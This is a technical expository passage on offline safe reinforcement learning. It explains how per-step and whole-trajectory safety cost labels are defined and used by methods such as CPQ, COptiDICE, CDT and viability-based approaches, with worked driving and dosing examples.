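# Step-level and trajectory-level safety signals in offline safe reinforcement learning

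## Offline safe reinforcement learning and the source of its cost labels

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical reward, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed log of past behaviour. Offline safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a safety cost, and looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible while keeping the total cost within a set limit. This is appealing in driving, industrial control and clinical decisions, where experiments on the real system are expensive or dangerous. The log may itself contain unsafe behaviour. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) gives the example of high-speed collisions in a self-driving log.

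Almost all offline safe reinforcement learning methods start from logs in which every step already has a correct cost label. In a simulator, a few lines of code can compute these labels. Outside simulators, people have to supply them, and people can judge a whole episode or a clip more easily than one second of driving.

### A driving log in numbers

In the invented log below, a car approaches a slower one that travels at a steady 14 metres per second. Each step lasts one second. The reward is the distance covered, in tens of metres, and the cost is 1 whenever the gap at the start of the step is under 10 metres.

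| Step | Speed (m/s) | Gap ahead (m) | Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | accelerate | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | 24 | hold speed | 2.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 16 | brake | 2.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 8 | brake hard | 1.8 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 4 | hold speed | 1.2 | 1 |

The state is what the program can observe at a given moment, here the speed and the gap. A transition, or step, consists of a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows: (20 m/s, 30 m), accelerate, (22 m/s, 24 m). The five steps in order make up the trajectory, and the number of steps is the horizon, T. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The driver who produced this log also followed a policy, called the behaviour policy, which is usually unknown.

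The last column lists the per-step costs. They sum to 2, which is the episodic cost, and the rewards sum to 9.4. The episode counts as safe with a budget of 2 but not with a budget of 1.

The standard model for this trade-off is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the field takes from Eitan Altman's work of the late 1990s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Write R(τ) for the total reward of a trajectory τ, C(τ) for its episodic cost and κ for the budget. The objective, in the form that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give it, is then

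$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa .$$

The expectation is over the trajectories that the policy π would produce, so the constraint only has to hold on average. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in nine out of ten episodes and 10 in the other has an expected cost of 1, which meets a budget of 1. Xu and colleagues call this a soft constraint, in contrast to a hard constraint, which forbids a violation at any step. Many papers also multiply later rewards and costs by powers of a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that distant steps count for less. The examples here omit the discount factor.

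### Why a fixed log is hard to learn from

Most reinforcement learning methods train a critic, a function Q(s, a) that predicts the total future reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The critic learns by bootstrapping, which means that for each logged step, training moves Q(s, a) towards the observed reward plus the critic's prediction for the next state s′ and the action a′ that the current policy would take there, even if a′ does not appear in the log.

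Suppose the current policy would swerve into the next lane at step 3. The log contains only braking in that state, so the critic has to estimate the value of swerving without data on it. Training pushes the policy towards actions with high values, so if the estimate is too high, the policy moves towards swerving, and the error spreads back into the values of steps 2 and 1. A program that could still drive would try the swerve and correct the estimate from the result, which isn't possible with a fixed log.

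Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this extrapolation error and showed how severe it can be. They trained DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm (one network for the policy, one for its values), on three logs from a simulated hopping robot. The first log held a million steps of deliberately noisy and varied behaviour. The second held a million steps from an expert, and the agent trained on it soon took non-expert actions whose values the critic had overestimated, and failed to learn. The third was shared by two agents that learned from it at the same time, one of which was also collecting the data. The other agent did worse in every trial. Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), uses a generative model of the logged actions to propose only actions that resemble them, and picks the one with the highest estimated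 value.

The tutorial by Levine and colleagues, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), treats this gap between the learned policy and the behaviour policy as the key challenge of the field. A safety constraint makes the problem worse, because a policy that has to keep its cost low will drift towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates. These errors matter more than errors in reward, as Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *COptiDICE*. A method needs only the order of two actions to choose the better one, so reward estimates can all be off by the same amount without harm, but a cost estimate is compared with a fixed budget, so its absolute size matters.

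### How the standard methods use step costs

The commonest approach adds a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier. The cost critic works like the reward critic with costs in place of rewards, and its update for each logged step is

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow c + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q_c(s',a')] ,$$

where c is the logged cost of that step. If the policy simply repeated what the driver did, the correct values for the five steps would be 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1. Accelerating at step 1 costs nothing at the time and still receives a value of 2, which is how the critic connects the early action with the later tailgating.

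The multiplier λ turns the constraint into a price. For any fixed λ the policy maximises reward minus λ times cost, an ordinary problem without a constraint. With λ = 0.5, step 4 is worth 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3; once λ passes 1.8, the step is worth less than nothing. Training adjusts the price as it goes. In the version that Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, combine with BCQ, the rule is

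$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha_\lambda (C_{\text{batch}} - \kappa)\big),$$

where C_batch is the average cost in the current batch of data and α_λ a step size. If the average cost is 2, the budget 1 and the step size 0.1, λ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and it keeps rising until the cost comes down to the budget. Below the budget it falls again. Since λ accumulates past violations, it tends to react late and then overshoot, and Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found costs that oscillated throughout training. They borrowed the fix from control engineering: besides the accumulated violation, their rule responds to the current violation and to how fast it is changing.

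In the offline setting, one would also require the policy to stay close to the behaviour policy. Xu and colleagues argue that this requirement can conflict with the safety constraint. If the log mixes safe and unsafe driving, a policy that matches it will be partly unsafe. Discarding the unsafe episodes removes the conflict but also many of the high-reward steps. Ideally, training would achieve stitching, where the policy combines good parts of different trajectories, including unsafe ones.

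Their own algorithm, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. A generative model first learns the distribution of logged actions in each state. When the policy proposes an action that is unusual under this model, an extra term in the cost critic's training raises the action's predicted cost toward 1.5 times the budget. The reward critic then takes future value only from state-action pairs whose predicted cost is within the budget, and counts the rest as zero. Finally, the policy maximises the reward critic with the same mask, so an action over the limit counts as zero. The policy's objective has no penalty term for cost. Xu and colleagues had tried one in preliminary experiments, but it worked badly with a deliberately distorted cost critic.

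COptiDICE avoids separate critics and instead asks how often the new policy would visit each logged step. The central quantity is a ratio,

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)} ,$$

the frequency of a state and action under the new policy divided by their frequency in the data. The average of w(s, a) × c over the log then estimates the new policy's cost per step. Take a log of many episodes like the one above, where the average cost is 0.4 a step. A policy with weights of 1.2 on the first three kinds of step and 0.7 on the two tailgating ones would have an estimated cost of 0.28. The optimisation admits only weights that some policy could actually produce, penalises weights that stray far from 1, and keeps a multiplier for the budget. In early tests Lee and colleagues found that constraining the plain estimate could still lead to violations on deployment. They therefore constrain an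 upper bound: within a set distance of the actual data, the method finds the reweighting of the log that makes the cost look worst, and holds that figure to the budget. The result is a set of weights, from which a separate step has to extract a policy, as the derivation in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out.

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which trains a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, without a critic or a multiplier. The network learns to predict the logged action from recent states and actions, the reward still to come in the episode, and the cost still to come. In the driving log, the remaining cost at successive steps is 2, 2, 2, 2, 1. At run time the user sets the starting targets,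 such as a reward of 9 at a cost of at most 1, and the program subtracts the observed reward and cost after every step. The user can change the budget without retraining the network. Some targets are impossible to meet together, such as a very high reward at zero cost, and the network might pursue the reward by exceeding the budget. To prevent this, the training data include copies of the best trajectory within each budget, relabelled with an unattainable reward target, from which the network learns to give up reward rather than exceed the budget. CDT therefore needs step costs both in the log and while the policy acts.

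All four designs process the cost column step by step. None has a built-in way to use a trajectory that has only a single unsafe label for the whole trajectory, except by entering that label in the column as if it were a step cost.

### The DSRL benchmark

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from one collection, Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), which Liu and colleagues released with the benchmark paper cited above. It holds 38 datasets and over 75,000 trajectories, all from simulators.

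| Simulator | What it simulates | Datasets | Trajectories | Longest episode (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | robots that reach goals, press buttons, push objects, circle or run | 21 | 51,709 | 500–1,000 |
| BulletSafetyGym | balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots that run or circle | 8 | 14,498 | 100–500 |
| MetaDrive | driving in traffic | 9 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

To build the robot datasets, the team trained a range of online safe reinforcement learning algorithms and gradually raised or lowered the cost limit during training, so that the policies ranged from very cautious to very risky. They pooled the trajectories and plotted each one by its total cost and total reward. They then removed some trajectories from the crowded regions, leaving a dataset with a wide range of trade-offs between cost and reward. For MetaDrive, they instead varied the aggressiveness of a standard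 driver model.

Each DSRL dataset stores observations, next observations, actions, rewards and two kinds of end-of-episode marker, as earlier offline benchmarks do. DSRL adds a costs entry with a number for every step, which the simulator computes from a programmed rule. In MetaDrive, the vehicle incurs a cost for colliding, leaving the road or speeding. In the running tasks in the CDT paper by Liu and colleagues, the robot incurs a cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit.

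The same programmed cost function was used to train most of the policies that generated the log, to label the log, and to score the learned policy, so the training labels and the test agree by construction. DSRL includes a filter that rewrites up to 10% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost, high-reward ones, which tests what happens when some labels are wrong. Every step still has a cost label after filtering, so methods that need one can run. The published comparisons of CPQ, COptiDICE and CDT on these datasets therefore use complete step labels.

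### Labels that people can give

Real logs seldom come with such a function. A car's recorder stores speed, steering and camera images, a surgical video shows where the instruments went, and a warehouse robot logs its joint angles. None of these records contains a number for how unsafe each moment was. Gelo and colleagues observe that datasets collected without safety instrumentation lack the cost labels that constrained methods require, and that having experts add them step by step afterwards is intractable at scale. The MetaDrive part of DSRL, for example, has 9,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each. Labelling every step would require up to nine million labels, or 2,500 hours of work at one second per label, while rating whole episodes would require 9,000 judgements.

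Effort is not the only obstacle to labelling costs. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) stress in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* that in complex tasks it is hard to write down a cost function that reflects what people care about, however much time one has. For example, a driving instructor may be sure that a drive was dangerous but be unable to assign a cost to its third second.

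People and monitoring systems can only supply coarser labels. The table shows five kinds of label for the driving log above, with a budget of 1.

| Label | What the annotator or monitor provides | On the five-step log |
|---|---|---|
| Stop feedback | the point at which a monitor halted the episode | halt at step 4; step 5 never happens |
| Safe or unsafe segments | a verdict on a short run of steps | steps 1–3 safe, steps 4–5 unsafe |
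| Segment comparison | which of two segments is the safer | steps 1–3 safer than steps 3–5 |
| Episode verdict | safe or unsafe for the whole trajectory | unsafe |
| Collection of bad examples | a set of trajectories to avoid, beside a larger unlabelled log | the trajectory joins the set |

Stop feedback takes almost no extra effort to collect where a safety driver or an automatic cut-out is already in place, because these supervisors end an episode instead of scoring its parts. Segment verdicts need someone to watch clips. Gong and colleagues use segment verdicts for safety and ask for comparisons only about reward, because comparisons about cost are scarce and expensive to collect. Earlier work on language models had used comparisons about both reward and cost. Episode verdicts take the least effort of the deliberate judgements and are the least specific. The verdict "unsafe" would fit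 the driving log equally well if its two costs had fallen on steps 1 and 2, so these labels can fail to determine the step costs.

The timing of the labels also matters. Gelo and colleagues point out that two earlier methods, TraCeS for trajectory labels and RLSF for segment labels, require further annotator feedback during training. That may be impossible with a fixed log, since the people who labeled the episodes may no longer be available.

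Stop feedback can go directly into the costs column, with a 1 at the step where the stop occurs and a 0 at every other step. Gelo and colleagues used these labels as a baseline on a simulated highway. The resulting cost critic predicted almost no cost except at the final unsafe moment, even in states already dangerously close to other cars. In the five-step log, the single 1 would fall on step 4, where the driver was already braking hard.

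## What it means for safety to belong to a whole trajectory

The driver made the mistake well before that stop, by accelerating towards a slower car. That step has a cost of 0, and more careful labelling of the log would not change it. Because of cases like this, people call safety a property of the trajectory rather than the step. This description combines three questions whose answers can differ within one method: what makes behaviour unsafe, what a person or sensor evaluates, and how the learner uses the evaluation.

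*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) calls a trajectory unsafe when its total cost over the episode exceeds the budget. The learner does not use the step costs. Its labels are comparisons between two short clips and, for 200 trajectories, a yes-or-no label for whether the episode went over budget. A network trained on the comparisons gives each state a value, and an episode's score is the average of those values. The policy then copies the actions in the high-scoring episodes. Haroon and Fleming select whole episodes because weighting single steps failed in their tests.

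In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) have a cost for every logged step, but they add up the costs in each trajectory and use the totals to sort trajectories into desirable and undesirable ones. The policy then learns from both groups.

| Method | What defines safety | What carries the label | Where the learner applies the signal |
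|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | expected total cost | every step | every step |
| Gelo and colleagues | expected total cost | the point where a monitor halted the episode | every step, after reconstruction |
| Gong and colleagues (2025) | expected total cost | every step | whole trajectories |
| Haroon and Fleming | total cost of an episode | pairs of clips, and a sample of episodes | whole trajectories |

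How safety is labelled does not determine what is being judged. For example, people may only be able to judge whole episodes, but what they judge could still be a sum over steps, a single bad moment or an order of events.

### Four cases and the rules that fit them

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Four invented cases show why one is not enough:

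- A car crosses the stop line while the light is red.
- A nurse gives a patient a fifth dose of a drug with a limit of four.
- An operator opens valve B before valve A, although A has to be open first to relieve the pressure.
- A driver travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from a stationary lorry, holds speed for one more second before braking. The brakes take off 5 metres per second every second, so the car needs 40 metres to stop and now has 30.

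The red light calls for a rule that no step may break. With a per-step cost c and a threshold ξ, the rule is

$$\Pr_\pi[\,c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\,]=1 \quad\text{for every step } t .$$

Crossing the stop line on red has a cost of 1, and the cost limit ξ is 0, so a single transition is enough to make the drive unsafe. A label for the whole drive would only hide where the violation happened. The cost must be assigned to the crossing itself, not to being in the junction on red, because a car that entered on green may still be there when the light changes.

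A collision with the lorry also breaks a rule of this kind, because the car may not touch the lorry in any state. The rule correctly marks the episode as unsafe, but the cost arrives late. If the driver brakes as hard as possible from 30 metres, the car still hits the lorry after two seconds, at 10 metres per second. The collision became inevitable during the one-second step of steady driving before the braking, but that step has a cost of zero.

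With the drug, no dose breaks a rule by itself. Each adds 1 to a total, and the limit applies to the total:

$$C(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}c(s_t,a_t)\le\kappa .$$

Real dose limits usually apply per day, so a single total for a week in hospital would be too loose. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by giving each stretch of the episode its own limit l_k on expected cost, where the stretch starts at step k and runs for T_k further steps. This defines safety at a level between the single step and the whole episode.

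The valves are different, because the safe and the unsafe run contain the same two actions. If the log records only the actions, the two runs have the same total under any choice of per-step costs, c(open A) + c(open B), so no budget on a sum can tell them apart. The rule needs a function of the whole sequence, such as

$$g(\tau)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if B opens before A}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

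If the state includes the position of each valve, an ordinary step cost on "open B while A is shut" works. What the state leaves out therefore partly determines whether a rule depends on history. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) say that history-dependent rules are common in practice because the recorded state often contains too little information about the relevant past. Engineers who know the rule can also write it in a formal language. Wachi and colleagues mention linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "until" and "next", but they leave such rules out of their comparison.

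### An average budget and a budget on every episode

The standard CMDP applies its budget only to the average over episodes. The stricter alternative, an almost-sure constraint, applies it to every episode:

$$\Pr_{\pi}[\,C(\tau)\le\kappa\,]=1 .$$

Any policy that keeps every episode within budget also keeps the average cost within budget, but the reverse is not true. With a budget of 20, a policy whose cost is 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the other 10% has an expected cost of 10. That is half of what the average budget permits, but one episode in ten has five times the budgeted cost. When costs are never negative, an average of 10 guarantees only that at most half of all episodes reach 20.

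Whether a safety limit should apply to the average over episodes or to each episode depends on whether good episodes can make up for bad ones. A haulage company with a budget for tyre wear can reasonably average over trips. Drug dosing needs a limit for each patient, because giving nine patients low doses does not make up for giving the tenth an overdose.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports the gap in a simulated double pendulum with deterministic physics, designed so that better performance uses up more of the safety budget. Two standard methods for average budgets, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and a Lagrangian version of the policy-gradient algorithm TRPO, satisfied the constraint on average by favouring performance from some starting positions and safety from others. In some episodes, the pendulum behaved much as it did with no constraint. Both methods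 were online and could collect as much data as they needed, so a shortage of data does not explain the result.

Between the two versions lies a constraint on probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the form in which all the states of an episode have to stay inside a safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. With a budget in place of the safe set, the policy above passes at δ = 0.1 and fails at δ = 0.05. Such constraints are hard to optimise directly, so control theorists often replace the probability of entering an unsafe state with the expected number of visits, which is never smaller:

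$$\Pr_\pi[\text{some } s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\mathbf 1(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}})\Big].$$

Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps per episode at or below 0.1 guarantees that the probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode is also at most 0.1, but this can be far too strict. If a policy spends 100 steps in unsafe states in one episode out of ten and none in the others, the probability is 0.1 but the expected count is 10. The limit on the expected count would therefore rule out a policy that meets the limit on trajectories.

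### When a violation becomes final

Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, has a definition of safety that makes the link between steps and trajectories more exact. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave it in the 1980s. A property is a set P of permitted executions, and it is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

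$$\tau\notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n\ \ \forall \sigma:\ \ \tau_{1:n}\,\sigma\notin P .$$

A property is a safety property if every trajectory τ that violates it has a bad prefix. A bad prefix is a beginning τ₁:ₙ, the first n steps of τ, after which no continuation σ can satisfy the property. "The two trains never occupy the same track" is a safety property, because once both trains are on the same track, nothing that follows can undo the violation. "The train eventually arrives" is not one, because after any finite delay the train might still arrive.

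All four cases meet the definition. The shortest bad prefix ends when the car crosses the line, when the nurse gives the fifth dose, or when valve B opens with A still shut. In the late-braking case, the endpoint depends on which continuations count. The definition includes every conceivable continuation, even one where the car stops instantly, so the prefix ends at the impact. If only physically possible continuations count, it ends two seconds earlier, at the zero-cost step.

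A budget on every episode is also a safety property, as long as costs are never negative. Sootla and colleagues use the fact that the running total then cannot fall, which makes a limit on the final total equivalent to a limit on the running total at every step. If costs could be negative, for example because careful driving earned credits, an episode might exceed its budget midway and still finish within it, so no verdict would be final before the end.

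The average budget is not a property in this sense, because no single episode can violate it. An episode with a cost of 100 is allowed if enough others have a cost of 0. Labeling an individual episode "unsafe" therefore means applying a rule about trajectories instead of the average constraint.

### Can the same step be acceptable in one trajectory and not in another?

The final step of a bad prefix may look completely ordinary. The nurse's fifth dose is the same injection as the first. This suggests an argument that no judgement of single steps can be enough:

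1. Every episode has to keep its own total within the budget.
2. Two episodes can reach the same recorded state with different totals so far.
3. The same action in that state adds the same cost to both.
4. One total can then stay within the budget while the other goes over.
5. So no verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" that depends only on the state and the action is right for both episodes.

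Two patients can have the same pulse, blood pressure and pain score even though one has had two doses of a drug and the other four. Another dose would be safe for the first patient but an overdose for the second, and the record does not include earlier doses.

The argument is valid, but it applies to verdicts, not costs, because the dose adds exactly 1 to the cost in both cases. The argument gives reason to doubt that a policy can act properly on per-step costs when it sees only the current state, but not that those costs exist.

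It also needs the premise that each episode has its own budget. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows why this matters with a small example that has one state and two actions. Going left earns a reward, does one unit of damage and returns to the same state, while going right ends the episode. If no episode may suffer more than three units of damage, the best plan is to go left three times and then right. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot follow this plan, because it cannot track how many times it has gone left. If it goes left with any fixed probability above zero, it will sometimes do so four times in a row and exceed the limit. The only such policy that always keeps to the limit goes right immediately and earns the least.

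Now suppose the limit of three units applies to the average damage per episode. A policy that goes left with probability 0.75 and otherwise ends the episode will go left 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 times on average. It needs no memory to match the counting policy in expected reward and expected damage, although about 32% of its episodes (0.75⁴) exceed three units. Altman showed more generally that when constraints apply to expected sums, policies based only on the current state can do as well as any others. The argument from history therefore does not apply to the standard CMDP, provided that the state contains enough information for the costs to depend on it alone.

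Gong and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that most offline methods, such as CPQ and COptiDICE, rely on local cost constraints at each time step. They say this can lose sequential information about the trajectory's total cost, and that the resulting policies are often too cautious or else unsafe. But their formal objective is an expected total cost, and the sequence adds no information about that total once the state is adequate. Their claim therefore makes more sense as one about how methods learn.

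Read that way, it fits CPQ. At every step, CPQ's mask compares an action's predicted future cost with the whole budget, whatever the episode has already cost. With a budget of 20, an episode that has used up 15 may still take an action with a predicted cost of 18. The mask also rules out an action with a predicted cost of 25 even in a state that the policy reaches once in a hundred episodes, where a budget on average cost could easily allow it. Both failures that Gong and colleagues describe can follow from this. COptiDICE is a less convincing example because it constrains one weighted average over all logged steps and sets no limit on individual steps.

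### Putting the remaining budget into the state

The most direct reply to the argument is to deny that the two patients are in the same state. If the record included the number of doses so far, they would not be. Sootla and colleagues turn this into a general method by adding one variable z, the budget that remains. It starts at κ, and after every step

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma} .$$

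Without discounting and with a budget of 1, the remaining budget z is 1 at the start of each of the first four steps of the driving log, 0 at the start of the fifth, and −1 when the episode ends. Holding speed four metres behind the other car at step 5 is a violation because no budget is left, but it would have been within the budget with one unit left. The augmented state includes z, so it differs between these two cases, and a single step can again be judged safe or unsafe.

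While the remaining budget z is at least zero, the learner receives the normal objective. Once z is negative, every step carries a large penalty n. In the limit of an infinite penalty, a policy that is optimal with finite cost keeps every episode within the budget with probability one. In practice, n has to be finite. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but some reappeared at 10,000 and 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. On a more complex navigation task, a few episodes still exceeded the budget. When they removed z and kept the penalty, the double-pendulum policy left much of the budget unused because it had no information about how much remained.

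Castellano and colleagues go a step further and compute how much budget each action requires. Their minimal budget k* follows the recursion

$$k^*(s,a)=\max_{s'}\Big[d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k^*(s',a')\Big],$$

where the maximum runs over all next states that can occur, and d is 1 if the transition can do damage and 0 otherwise. An action is safe exactly when the remaining budget is at least k*. If hitting the lorry counts as one unit of damage, braking at 50 metres has k* = 0 and holding speed has k* = 1, although neither costs anything at the time. The number k* is the same in every trajectory, and only the budget that one compares it with changes. To compute it, one has to know which transitions are possible. A fixed log that happens to contain no example of a rare bad outcome would give too low a value.

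In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), Brahmanage and Kumar apply budget tracking to fixed logs. They train a cost critic for the most cautious policy that the log supports. Its values V*(s) and Q*(s, a) estimate the lowest expected future cost from state s, and from s after taking action a. The reward-seeking policy may take an action only if Q*(s, a) is at most its current budget δ.

In a deterministic environment, subtracting each cost from δ keeps the policy within its budget. With chance involved, this breaks down. Suppose an action costs nothing and leads with equal probability to a state where V* is 0 or to one where V* is 20. Its expected future cost is 10, so a budget of 10 permits it. After the unlucky outcome 10 units remain, every available action needs at least 20, and the policy has no permissible choice. Brahmanage and Kumar replace the subtraction with

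$$\delta' = V^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

which, without discounting, sets the new budget to 0 after the lucky outcome and 20 after the unlucky one. The average is still 10. The price is that the unlucky episode now costs at least 20 against an original budget of 10. Their guarantee is accordingly for the expected cost, so this form of tracking serves the average constraint and gives up the one on every trajectory.

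In their tests, the average cost was within the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks. They also trained a policy on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. It came within 555 metres of another vessel in 26% of scenarios, compared with 30% for the human captains, and reached its destination in 88%. Some rival methods had fewer close encounters but reached the destination much less often. Although the ship movements were real, the costs came from a programmed rule, which assigned a cost of 1 for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. Both Sauté RL and this method require the cost of each step during training, and also while the policy acts if they subtract exact costs.

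### Keeping every trajectory within budget from a log

One offline method keeps the strict constraint. TREBI, which Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, chooses a distribution over whole trajectories in place of a rule for single actions. Let p(τ) be the distribution of logged behaviour. TREBI looks for the distribution q with the highest expected reward that gives no probability to trajectories over the budget b and stays within a distance ε of p, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution has a simple form:

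$$q(\tau)\propto\begin{cases}p(\tau)\,e^{\alpha R(\tau)} & \text{if } C(\tau)\le b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The solution keeps only the trajectories within the budget and gives more weight to those with higher reward, with α controlling how strongly. It exists if logged trajectories stay within the budget with probability at least e^(−ε). If 10% of them do, ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3, and if none do, no ε is large enough.

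The probability-one guarantee applies to q, and a real system follows q exactly only when the environment is deterministic. In a random environment, the filter can make a risky action look safe because it keeps only the lucky outcomes. For example, if an overtaking manoeuvre ends in a crash half the time, q includes only the successful attempts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is not strictly equivalent to the original problem under random dynamics, and they rely on the distance limit to contain the error. Their logs record the cost of each step, but the formula for q uses only whether each episode's total cost is within the budget.

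### States from which a violation is still avoidable

Late braking needs no memory of past costs. What matters is what can still happen, and there is a long tradition in control theory of computing exactly that. A state is feasible, or viable, if some policy can avoid a violation at every later step. At 20 metres per second, being 50 metres from the lorry is feasible and being 30 metres away is not. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the usual mathematical framework, takes a function h(s) that is positive in states of violation and computes

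$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_{t} h(s_t).$$

The value is a maximum over time instead of a sum, so it measures the worst moment on the best available path. A state is feasible if this value is at most 0.

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) build h from the logged costs, setting it to −1 where the cost is 0 and 25 where it is positive. In the lorry example, braking at 50 metres has a value of −1, while holding speed has the worst possible value, 25, even though the cost at that step is 0. Their policy optimises reward where the critic classifies the situation as feasible and reduces the violation where it does not, with no multiplier to trade one against the other. They report that it met the cost limits on every DSRL task they tested.

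A critic of this kind has to learn with a discount factor, which makes distant violations count for less. With their values of h, an unavoidable violation n steps ahead gives the current state a value of 26γⁿ − 1. At γ = 0.99, this value is negative when n is more than about 324, so the state counts as feasible even though a violation is unavoidable. This hardly matters for braking, but it could matter in DSRL, where some episodes last 1,000 steps.

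Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the discount by working with sets. They begin with K₀, all states without a violation. Each round keeps only the states from which some action leads with certainty into the current set:

$$K_{k+1}=K_k\cap\{s:\ \text{some action } a \text{ has } \Pr(s'\in K_k\mid s,a)=1\}.$$

With one-second steps, the car 30 metres from the lorry stays in the set after the first round, because it has not yet crashed one second later. It is removed in the second round. The car at 50 metres is never removed. With each round, the set shrinks towards the viability kernel, which contains the states from which an agent can avoid violations indefinitely. A network learns each round's set from logged transitions. A transition is a positive example if it contains no violation and ends in the previous round's set.

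Wang and Zhang checked this on a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle, where they could compute the true set numerically. The new method's set had a 99.3% overlap with the true set, against 94.5% for FISOR, an earlier method with a discounted critic. FISOR wrongly rejected 5.5% of the safe states but accepted no unsafe ones, while the new method accepted 0.4% of the unsafe ones. The new method's average cost stayed within the limit on all 17 DSRL tasks tested. This safety came partly from checking individual actions and partly from the underlying policy, which copied high-reward trajectories with a total cost of at most 10. On its own, that policy came close to the cost limit on the eight robot tasks.

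The proof that the learned set is correct assumes deterministic transitions and requires safe continuations to appear often enough in the log. If the log contains no escape from a state, that state will appear to lead inevitably to a safety violation, even when escape is possible.

Feasibility methods need only a yes-or-no violation flag at each step, not a full cost column. In principle, a monitor that halted every episode at exactly the first violation would supply these flags, with "yes" for the violating step and "no" for every earlier one. But these methods forbid all violations, so they cannot use a budget that allows some cost. To handle the drug limit, they would need the running dose in the state and a flag for exceeding the limit. For the valves, the state would have to record which one is open.

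Low and Kumar start from trajectories that someone has labelled, for instance as safe or unsafe, and train a model to estimate how much each partial trajectory contributes to the label. They do this without step labels or a state that contains the relevant history. The model's input includes the past, as a bad prefix does, so the same dose can count differently for two patients with different histories. However, the labels apply only to complete trajectories, so the model has to infer where the bad prefix ends.

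## Why trajectory labels do not determine per-step costs

Inferring step costs from labels on whole trajectories is like working out the price of each item from shopping receipts that list the items but show only the total. With enough different baskets, one can solve for every price. But if two items always appear in the same proportion, more such receipts can't determine their individual prices.

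A log can fail to determine the step costs even in the easiest case, where the recorded state contains everything relevant, a given kind of step always has the same cost, and each label is the exact total cost of an episode.

### One equation per trajectory

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, set up the problem for rewards, and the same algebra works for costs. Let d_i(s, a) be the number of times that trajectory i contains action a in state s, c(s, a) the unknown cost of that step and y_i the label. Each trajectory then gives one equation, and together they form a linear system:

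$$\sum_{s,a} d_i(s,a)\,c(s,a)=y_i , \qquad\text{or}\qquad Dc=y .$$

Each row of the matrix D records how many times one trajectory visits each kind of step. A trajectory with T different steps gives one equation in T unknown costs, so its total cost alone cannot determine the individual costs. More trajectories help only if they visit the steps in different proportions.

The null space of D contains every change v to the step costs that alters no label:

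$$\mathcal N(D)=\{v : Dv=0\}.$$

If the costs c fit the labels, so does c + v for every v in the null space of D. The labels therefore determine the costs only if the null space contains only zero. This happens when the rank of D, the largest number of linearly independent rows, equals the number of kinds of step.

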